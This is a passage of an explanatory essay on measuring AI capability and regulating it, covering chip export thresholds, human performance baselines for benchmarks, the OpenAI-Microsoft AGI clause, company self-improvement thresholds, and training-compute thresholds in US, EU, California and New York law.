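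This rule makes sense only as a concession to what the government could enforce, and looks absurd as a way to measure computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security said the 0.75 limit took account of Chinese clusters already on the list of the 500 fastest computers. The bureau kept control of specialised machines, which few companies made, and stopped trying to control the rest. Few sales still needed permission anyway. By its own count, the Department of Commerce approved 32 computer export licences worth $96.9 million in fiscal 2001 and 13 worth $4.4 million in fiscal 2005. Governments raised the limit again after international meetings in 2009 and 2011.

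The 2006 formula also stopped counting all operations on short numbers, the kind of operations AI would later depend on, because they had inflated the ratings of cheap processors by up to a factor of two.

### The AI chip limits of October 2022

Neural networks tolerate rounding errors, so the chips that train them do most of their work on 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. Adjusted peak performance, which is based on 64-bit operations, is almost useless for measuring such chips. Nvidia's H800, which a Chinese company used to train one of the best models of 2024, performs about one trillion 64-bit operations a second. With the 0.3 weighting, that is 0.3 WT, less than half the limit set in 2006.

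The Commerce Department's rule of 7 October 2022 again counted operations on short numbers. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip met two conditions. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers used, had to be at least 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The rule included the second condition because training a large model means spreading the work over thousands of chips that constantly pass results to each other.

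Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for AI, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Multiplying 312 by the 16-bit length gives 4,992, and the chip's links ran at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, Nvidia could avoid it by changing either one, and it chose to slow the links. The A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with links that ran at 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 Nvidia made the H800 in the same way from the much faster H100.

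| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Multiplied by 16 | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | **400** | 2,039 |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 989 | 15,824 | **400** | 3,350 |
| H20 | **148** | **2,368** | 900 | 4,000 |

### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023 the department removed the condition on links. It kept the product of speed and bit length, now named total processing performance, and required a licence for any chip that scored 4,800 or more, however slow its links were. This stopped sales of the A800 and H800 to China.

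To prevent buyers from using more, smaller chips instead, the department added a second measure, performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip that scored at least 1,600 needed a licence if its density was at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify the government before exporting chips in a middle band between the permitted and the restricted ones. This band covered scores of at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and scores of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

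Nvidia's next chips for China stayed within these limits. The H20 scored 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400. Its area was about 814 square millimetres, which gave it a density of 2.9, low enough to avoid the density restrictions as well. The L20 scored about 1,900 and had a density of 3.1, while the L2 was denser but scored about 1,540. Nvidia also cut the score of its RTX 4090, a gaming chip that the density test did not cover, from about 5,300 to about 4,700 and sold the slower version as the RTX 4090 D.

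Nvidia made the H20's arithmetic speed 85% lower than the H100's. It kept the links between chips at full speed and increased memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can read its own memory), because the export-control test no longer included either one.

American policy has since changed direction more than once. A January 2025 framework would have capped most countries' chip imports at a total processing performance of 790 million each over three years, or about 50,000 H100s. The Trump administration withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. By August it had agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue. In December the president said Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory,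 in return for a 25% share.

A January 2026 rule set numerical thresholds to carry out that announcement. Officials would consider exports to China case by case if a chip scored below 21,000 and had a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 limit, and has a bandwidth of 4,800. The rule also capped shipments of a chip to China at half of what its maker had shipped to American customers.

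### Did the unit fail, or did the rule work?

A limit on speed is meant to make sellers offer slower chips, so a company that does so has obeyed the rule. On that view, the H20 shows the limit working, even though Nvidia redesigned its chips by reducing the specification it could most easily give up and was selling to the same customers within weeks.

The A800 and H800 fit the first reading better. Slower links hamper training, but engineers can partly work around them. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reported in December 2024 that it had reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. The model was competitive with the best American models at the time. Officials evidently agreed that the limit had missed its purpose, because they abandoned it a year after imposing it.

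Whether Nvidia gamed the score with the H20 is harder to judge, because it depends on how the buyer uses the chip. Training is mostly arithmetic, and the H20 was far weaker at that, so for training Nvidia had not gamed the score. But when a chip runs a finished model for a single user, it has to read the whole model from memory to produce each word or part of a word, and the arithmetic takes little time by comparison. An H20 can read a 70-gigabyte model 57 times a second (4,000 gigabytes per second ÷ 70), while an H100 can read it only 48 times, so the H20 was faster for this work. When the department wrote the 2023 rule, training was the main concern. Over the next year, developers began to get better answers by letting models reason at length before replying, which made running models much more important. The H20's score was as accurate as before, but it had become a worse guide to the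 chip's value, which is closer to Goodhart's problem than to cheating.

The officials who wrote the rule did not act as if they were content, so I would not read too much into what it "sought". In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip around the rule's threshold to enable AI, she would control it the next day.

 Her department then left the H20 alone for more than a year.

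### What peak speed leaves out

Peak speed is the speed a chip would reach if it never had to wait for data. Well-run training typically achieves 35 to 50% of it, and badly tuned work 10 to 20%. Much of the difference comes from software, so two buyers with identical chips can get very different amounts of computing from them.

A limit on each chip also doesn't cap how many chips a buyer can have. In 2025 Huawei began selling a system that links 384 of its own AI chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, estimated that the system had about 1.7 times the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's leading 72-chip system and used about four times the electricity. This is the cluster problem again, though AI chips are much harder to obtain than personal computers were in 2000 because very few factories can make them.

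The January 2026 rule added memory bandwidth to the test, which deals with the H20's advantage but creates a new gap. The rule counts the bandwidth of DRAM, the usual kind of memory, which sits outside the processor. Groq, an American company, designs chips that keep the model in a different kind of memory on the processor itself, so their DRAM bandwidth is zero no matter how quickly they can read a model.

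### Speed and total operations

All these limits apply to a rate, the number of operations a chip can perform each second (FLOP/s), whereas the laws on training compute count the total number of operations (FLOP). The difference is like that between a car's top speed and the distance it has travelled, though the similar abbreviations make the two easy to confuse.

DeepSeek's V3 shows how a chip's speed relates to the total computation used in training. The model took about 2.8 million chip-hours to train. At the H800's peak 16-bit speed, that would be about 10^25 operations, but the usual estimate is 3.3 × 10^24, a third as many. The total also depends on the number of chips, the length of the run and how well the engineers used the chips.

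Slow chips can therefore perform any total number of operations, given enough time or enough chips. A run of 10^26 operations that takes 20,000 H100s about 145 days would take 20,000 H20s about 970 days at the same utilization. A buyer could also finish in 145 days by using roughly 134,000 H20s. The export limit raises the cost of a large training run in China but doesn't cap its size.

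## Human performance as the yardstick for AI, 1950 to 2026

Operations per second measure a chip's speed, but researchers have mostly described what an AI system can do by comparing it with people. They began doing so before the field had a name. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes.

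Alan Turing's 1950 prediction about the imitation game specified a time limit and a pass mark, while many later claims of "human-level" AI don't specify both. The pass mark was quite low, since the machine only had to fool the interrogator three times in ten. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the game in 2025 with students and people they recruited online. Interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 36% of conversations, enough to meet Turing's figure. When the researchers also told the model to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, the share rose to 73%.

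Chess offered a finer scale. The physicist Arpad Elo devised a rating that rises when a player does better than expected and falls when the player does worse. The gap between two ratings predicts the result:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A chess player rated 200 Elo points above an opponent is expected to score about 76% of the available game points. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and ratings can still distinguish between later programs because their opponents improve too. But strong programs now play almost entirely against each other, so a rating of 3,600 on a computer list is not on the same scale as the 2,882 that Magnus Carlsen reached against people.

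Most AI tests score a model on a benchmark rather than against an opponent. Researchers compare that score with a human baseline, which is the score of a stated group of people on the same tasks. The baseline depends heavily on who was in the group.

### Two famous baselines

ImageNet was the leading test of image recognition in the early 2010s. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to, and it made an error if all five were wrong. The widely quoted human error rate, 5.1%, came from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test, using a screen that showed examples of every category. A second annotator practised on 100 images, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong. Olga Russakovsky and colleagues reported both results in their 2015 paper on the competition.

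In February 2015 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94% and put "surpassing human-level performance" in their title. The human benchmark was Karpathy's error rate of 5.1%, or about 77 mistakes, and his sample was small enough that his true rate could easily have been anywhere from 4 to 6%. If the second annotator had been the benchmark, the winning program of 2013, with an error rate of 11.7%, would already have been superhuman. A dog breeder might have set a lower human error rate than Karpathy, because more than a hundred of the categories were breeds of dog. About a quarter of Karpathy's mistakes happened because he didn't realise that the correct category was on the list.

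GLUE, a set of nine English-language tests from 2018, had a larger human sample. Nikita Nangia and Samuel Bowman hired crowdworkers and gave them 20 practice examples for each test. Five workers then answered each of up to 500 questions, and the majority answer counted. Their average score was 87.1, which models passed within months.

The majority rule raises the human score. If each worker is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions and they make their mistakes independently, a majority of five is right 94% of the time. Real workers find the same questions confusing, so the gain is smaller. The workers also had far less practice than the models. On one of the tests, which asked whether two questions from the website Quora meant the same thing, the workers got 80% right and the best models about 90%. The models had trained on more than 360,000 labelled pairs and had learned how Quora's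 labellers drew the line. Nobody could learn that from the 20 examples the workers saw, so they were partly guessing.

### Same people, different conditions

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a human baseline moves when only the viewing conditions change. The study first checked the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks that ask questions about pictures. Of these reports, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without the number of participants. One report mentioned a time limit for the people it tested.

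They then tested 153 people on 960 questions from ten of these benchmarks. In the main study, 100 online participants answered questions under all four conditions in the table. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

| Time to look at the picture | When the question appeared | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the picture | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after | 68.7% |
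| As long as the person wanted | After the picture | 75.8% |
| As long as the person wanted | Before and after | 81.0% |

Kang and colleagues also ran 20 models on the same questions. Thirteen beat people who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. A law that applied to any model "exceeding human performance" on this test would cover thirteen models or six, depending on the conditions under which people were tested, which benchmark reports almost never give.

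Even the best condition did not show the upper limit of human performance. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human score is 98.95%, but participants in this study scored at most 60.6%. They couldn't zoom in, and some of the details were probably too small to see on their screens. The comparison is rough because the published score covers the full benchmark in its original format, but sampling is unlikely to explain a gap of 38 points.

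Human baselines matter most for safety when the tasks are dangerous, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure that could help make a weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations. Under it, developers should state how many people they tested, what qualifications those people had and how they recruited them. Developers should also report any important difference between the human test and the model's, or explain why they have no human comparison. A regulator could then see that "expert level" meant, for example, six graduate students without internet access, but would still have to judge whether that group was a suitable comparison.

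### From 8% to 74% in under two years

Once models pass the human score on a benchmark, researchers learn less and less from it about how the models differ. They call this saturation. SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, followed GLUE for this reason, and models passed its human baseline in about a year and a half.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, January 2025) was meant to remain difficult for AI models for longer than earlier tests had. Nearly a thousand specialists wrote questions at the edge of their fields, and the organisers considered a question only if leading models failed it. The best model in the paper scored 8% on the full set. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

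The two figures somewhat overstate the change. Fable 5.2 had tools, and the 2025 models did not. The starting score was also low partly because the organisers had removed questions that models could answer at the time. Still, no adjustment of this kind comes close to explaining the 66-point rise.

Nobody knows how much higher scores on the exam can go, because some of its official answers are wrong and a model that answers those questions correctly loses marks. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it examined conflicted with published evidence. The exam's organisers later put the figure for that part at about 18%. They have since issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, and Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68% on it in October 2026.

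The exam also lacks an ordinary human baseline. A specialist in Greek inscriptions can't answer the questions on quantum chemistry, so the "human" level that models are approaching is the combined knowledge of hundreds of specialists.

### Why hard questions run out

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe saturation as a form of depreciation. In their model, a system's score *s* is its true quality *q* plus two errors:

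s = q + ξ + ε ÷ B

Here ξ is a systematic bias, for example because the questions leaked into the training data, and ε is random noise. *B* is the benchmark's validity, and as it falls the noise grows. Validity is a sum over all the questions:

B = Σ ω × φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Each question has a weight ω and a difficulty θ, and *c* is the capability of the best current models. The function φ is largest when difficulty and capability match, because a question that every model gets right or every model gets wrong does not distinguish between models. *z* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the question has leaked or developers have tuned their models to it.

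Suppose a test has 60 easy questions, 30 medium and 10 hard, each with a weight of 1. A question adds its full weight to B if its difficulty matches the level of the best models, one-fifth if it is one level off, and nothing if it is two levels off. When the best models are at the easy level, B is 60 + 6 = 66. When they reach the hard level, B falls to 6 + 10 = 16. The variance of the noise is proportional to 1 ÷ B², so it becomes 17 times as large. If five of the hard questions leak, B drops to 11 and the variance is 36 times the original.

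Restoring B requires new questions at the level of the best models, and Esposito and Zhang argue that the cost of writing them rises faster and faster because so few people can do it. Private benchmark makers also get only part of the benefit that a good test brings to others, so they invest too little.

The mathematics mostly restates these assumptions, and the noise term is an odd way to describe saturation. Scores on a saturated test usually bunch near the top instead of scattering, so models of different quality get the same score.

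The evidence on cost is also too thin to support the argument. It comes from micro1, a company that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation and so benefits if they are thought scarce. On its platform, over a thousand lawyers, doctors, engineers and finance specialists earned on average 15 to 25% more per hour than in their main jobs. The premium for the hardest tasks was about 28 percentage points higher than for the easiest. These premiums suggest scarcity, but developers of frontier models could easily afford them. People can also write some hard questions without knowing the answers, because a computer can check a proof of a theorem that nobody has proved before, or test whether a program runs faster than the best one so far.

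The paper is more persuasive on how saturation affects regulation. A rule that applies to models scoring above 80% on some exam might cover one unusual system in its first year and every new model in its third, much as the limit of 195 MTOPS came to cover personal computers. Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions in current use secret while publishing how the test's makers choose, check and retire them. Secret questions would last longer, but a developer could no longer work out in advance whether the rule would cover its model. That predictability is one of the main attractions of counting operations.

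### The clause that depended on AGI

The best-known contract with terms that depended on comparing AI with human performance was between OpenAI and Microsoft. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The companies' 2019 agreement used nearly the same words, as *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* reported when the contract became an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology from then on.

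The definition leaves open whether "most" work means most jobs, most hours or most wages, and whether the people to outperform are average workers or the best in each trade. It also doesn't mention cost, so a system that did an accountant's job at ten times the salary might count. Fortune (2025) notes that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and that Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

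A later agreement, from 2023, reportedly added a financial threshold for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a report by The Information that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as an addition to the test of outperforming humans, and notes that OpenAI didn't expect its first annual profit until 2029. Microsoft was planning in early 2023 for a return of $92 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026). So the clause would probably not have ended Microsoft's rights until its investment was on course to pay off.

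Profit is a poor proxy for capability. If several companies had systems that could do most human work, competition might push prices down until none of them made much money. A company with a modest product and no rivals could earn $100 billion. Profit is easier to audit than general intelligence, although the reported wording concerned the *ability* to generate it.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply. Microsoft would receive a share of OpenAI's revenue until the panel verified AGI, and would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or 2030, whichever came first. But its rights to OpenAI's models and products now ran to 2032 whether or not AGI arrived. If Microsoft used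 OpenAI's technology to develop AGI itself before a declaration, compute thresholds would limit its models.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI was unchanged, but an amendment that April made it irrelevant. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" (OpenAI, 2026). Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was dead, and The Decoder also reported that it was gone. After seven years, two wealthy companies with good reason to settle what "outperform humans" meant had instead chosen dates and a cap on payments. Hugh Dalton made a similar choice when he replaced the horsepower formula with a flat £10 tax.

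### When a model can replace a researcher

AI companies also use human equivalence in their policies for when they must add safeguards or stop. Many of the triggers in these policies concern AI research itself, because a model that could do a researcher's job might help build its successor faster than people could check the results.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant," compared with what those researchers could do in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to "a superhuman research-scientist agent," or if, for several months, it produces each generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. OpenAI must strengthen security at High and halt further development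 at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Other companies used different people as the yardstick. In October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set a threshold at the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic." Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used a team of Google's AI researchers and required the model to cost about as much as the team. A mid-career assistant, a junior employee and a team have different levels of ability, and none of these policies gives a way to convert one into another.

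Using 2024 as the baseline year was sensible because the standard would otherwise rise as researchers used better AI. But the baseline gets harder to apply every year. By late 2026 hardly anyone at these companies works as people did in 2024, so each company has to estimate how fast its staff would be without tools they now use all day. Anthropic applied its own threshold partly by asking a small group of employees who used Claude Opus 4.5 heavily whether it could replace a junior researcher. These employees know the work well, but their answers help determine whether their own employer faces stricter rules.

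*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, makes a similar complaint about the Critical threshold. OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" is, and self-improvement was the only risk category in its GPT-5.5 report that no outside evaluator had tested. The essay also calls a fivefold speed-up too permissive, since Anthropic used a factor of two. It proposes that OpenAI halt when an independent body finds that a model can complete tasks that take a skilled person two months. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, is less critical of the lower threshold, High, and accepts that it is not set too high, because models below it "aren't scary in this category."

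OpenAI is also trying to build what the Critical threshold describes. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, lists "building an automated AI researcher" among the company's main goals. The staff who judge whether a model has reached the threshold therefore work for a company that would consider reaching it both a success and a reason to stop.

These thresholds may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model came near the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). This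 requirement would apply whether or not the model could replace anyone.

### Uneven ability and the standards people already use

Critics of human comparison object that a single level hides uneven ability. A model can be far better than any person at one part of a job and worse than a beginner at another, so an average describes neither part accurately. Kang and colleagues' results on the picture questions give some evidence of this. Each of the 20 models tested correctly answered 32 to 71 questions that most people got wrong even with unlimited time, and some models also missed hundreds of others. A model and a person with equal scores may therefore get quite different questions wrong.

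Defenders of the human yardstick reply that law and working life already depend on human standards. Courts ask what a reasonable person would have done, patent offices consider what would be obvious to someone with ordinary skill in the field, and states license lawyers by examination. Nobody has a better unit for most of these purposes, and non-specialists can at least understand a human standard.

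The bar exam shows the limits of using human performance to measure AI. In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had scored around the top 10% of candidates. Eric Martínez re-examined the claim in 2024 and found that the comparison relied on a February sitting, when many candidates are retaking the exam after failing it. He put the same score at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates and the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was around the 15th percentile of those who passed.

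Even a correct percentile would mean less for a model than for a person. Examiners don't test whether a candidate can remember last week's meeting with a client or notice that a letter is missing a page, because nearly everyone who can pass a licensing exam can do these things. Developers can't assume the same of a model that passes, so an exam that works well for people may have poor construct validity when a model takes it.

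Labour standards handle unevenness better in one respect, because an employer can't replace a worker with a system that fails at an essential part of the job. But this makes full replacement a late warning. If a model did 80% of a research team's work instantly and people did the other 20% at their usual speed, the team would work five times as fast. That would meet OpenAI's speed test for Critical if models improved equally fast as a result, although the company would still need its researchers. The speed test is probably the more useful of the two tests for Critical, even though it can only confirm an acceleration that has already lasted months.

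Comparison with humans helps least above human level, where companies now want to set limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that on 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up. Every human baseline lies below the first of those steps. The chess rating scale continues past Carlsen because programs can play one another, and such an agreement would need some equivalent for research, hacking or persuasion.

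## How a count of training operations entered the law, 2023 to 2025

Export controls limit how fast a chip can calculate. Starting in October 2023, lawmakers in Washington, Brussels, California and New York wrote rules about the total number of calculations used to train a model. They set thresholds of either 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP for general-purpose models and attached quite different duties to them.

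### Six operations per parameter per token

A developer can estimate training compute with one multiplication:

C = 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model processes in training.

The six is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find how to change each parameter to reduce the error. This takes two more calculations of about the same size, one to pass the error back from layer to layer and one to work out the changes, which adds four operations.

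Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is nearly four times the European threshold but only 38% of the American one.

Chip records can be used to check the estimate. Meta reported 30.84 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which it ran at around 40% of peak speed. Multiplying the hours by that speed gives about 4.4 × 10^25 operations, 16% more than the estimate. The difference doesn't matter here, but it could decide whether California's law applies to a model at 9 × 10^25.

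N in the formula should also count only the parameters a model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With 37 billion and the model's 14.8 trillion training tokens, the formula gives the usual estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold. Using all 671 billion would give 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

Unlike the export rules for chips, the training thresholds don't adjust for the length of the numbers, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts as much as one on 32-bit numbers.

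### The executive order of October 2023

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 was the first of these rules. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, and any model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, with more than 10^23. Developers had to tell the government about any training they were doing or planning above these thresholds, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and what they found when they tested the model by attacking it (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). The order did not forbid them to train or release any model.

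It also required reports from owners of computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second. At that speed a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, so the two thresholds were reasonably consistent.

The biological threshold was a thousand times lower because specialised biological models need far less computing. Heim and Koessler were unsure that this lower threshold made sense. There was little research on whether more computing makes such models more capable, data quality seemed to matter more than it does for general models, and many laboratories could afford a run of that size. By July 2024 one model had probably crossed the biological threshold, while no developer had officially reported a general model above 10^26 operations.

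Under the order, the Secretary of Commerce could change the thresholds without going back to Congress or the president. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The European presumption

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, regulated AI mainly by its use, for example in hiring or policing. ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations, and lawmakers then added separate rules for general-purpose models and sorted the models by training compute (CERRE, 2025). CERRE, a Brussels think tank, considers this a significant departure from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a technology works.

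Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the Act presumes that they do if training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Developers of these models must notify the Commission within two weeks. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

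A developer whose model crosses the threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as systemic based on other criteria, including its number of users and the quality of its training data. The count of operations is therefore less decisive in Europe than in California, where the law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and no others.

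In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to count training operations. Developers may use any method they believe is accurate to within 30%. They must include fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and the computing used to produce artificial training data. They should notify the Commission before training starts if they expect to cross the threshold. The guidelines also use 10^23 FLOP as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties such as documentation.

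A company that modifies someone else's model can take on the original developer's duties. Out-Law News reported that the draft guidelines set the threshold for systemic-risk models at a third of 10^25 FLOP, and that the EU's AI Office knew of no modification that large. The final guidelines instead compare the compute used for the modification with the compute used to train the original model. The fixed figure applies only if the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute.

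The Commission can amend the 10^25 figure by a delegated act, a form of secondary law that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. It has been considering a change for some time. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher number to spare their own companies, and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for that year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had still not committed itself to a change in April 2026, although Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the existing threshold within months.

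The threshold was still 10^25 operations that September, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a paper on the regulation of AI after training. Ignoring it had also become riskier for developers, because on 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

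### California and New York

California's legislature passed its first bill with a compute threshold, SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut these models down completely, pay for yearly outside audits, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because it selected models by size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

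A year later Newsom signed the transparency act, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has the same 10^26 threshold but requires much less of developers. The public report for any frontier model has to include little more than a website, a way to contact the developer, a release date, and the model's languages, formats, intended uses and restrictions. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

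The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", a company that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. It must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments in the public report, and regularly send the state its assessments of the risks from using its models internally. Only large developers face civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, so the act sets no fine for a start-up that trains a model with 10^26 operations and ignores its duties.

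The California count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Duties apply to whoever has used, or intends to use, that much computing, so a company that downloads an open model and uses a little computing to adapt it doesn't become a frontier developer.

In California, only the legislature can change the threshold. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update it. The department must consider how simple the test is, whether developers could tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders could verify it. Those criteria favour a count of operations over almost any other measure.

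New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's law, but the version Governor Kathy Hochul first signed, in December 2025, applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) notes an unusual clause that also counted a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer had spent at least $5 million on transferring abilities into it from an existing frontier model.

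An amending act dropped that clause and the spending test. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's definition of a frontier model and its $500 million revenue test almost word for word. New York is stricter in other respects. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, repeat violations can cost a large developer $3 million each, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers, can write further reporting rules.

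| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Extra test | Who can change the threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26; 10^23 for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | None | Secretary of Commerce | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notify, evaluate, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | Developer can rebut; Commission can add models | European Commission | In force |
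| SB 1047 | 10^26 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, audits | Training cost above $100 million | State agency, from 2027 | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | Public report, incident reports | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature | In force |
| RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | As in SB 53, with faster incident reports | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Legislature | Takes effect January 2027 |

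### Why 10^25 and 10^26

Neither the executive order nor the AI Act gives a calculation for its threshold, and both thresholds are powers of ten. How they compare with the models of 2023 explains most of the choice. The leading model that year was OpenAI's GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The European threshold was about half that estimate, and the American one was about five times it.

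Heim and Koessler describe two strategies for setting a threshold. The first sets it above every existing model, so that it applies only to the next generation, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. The second sets it at the level of the best existing models, so that it also covers systems that already show some warning signs and lets a government check what their developers report about them. The American order used the first strategy and the European Act used the second. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) quotes the Commission's reason from its answers to the public, which said that the capabilities of models above 10^25 operations were "not yet well enough understood".

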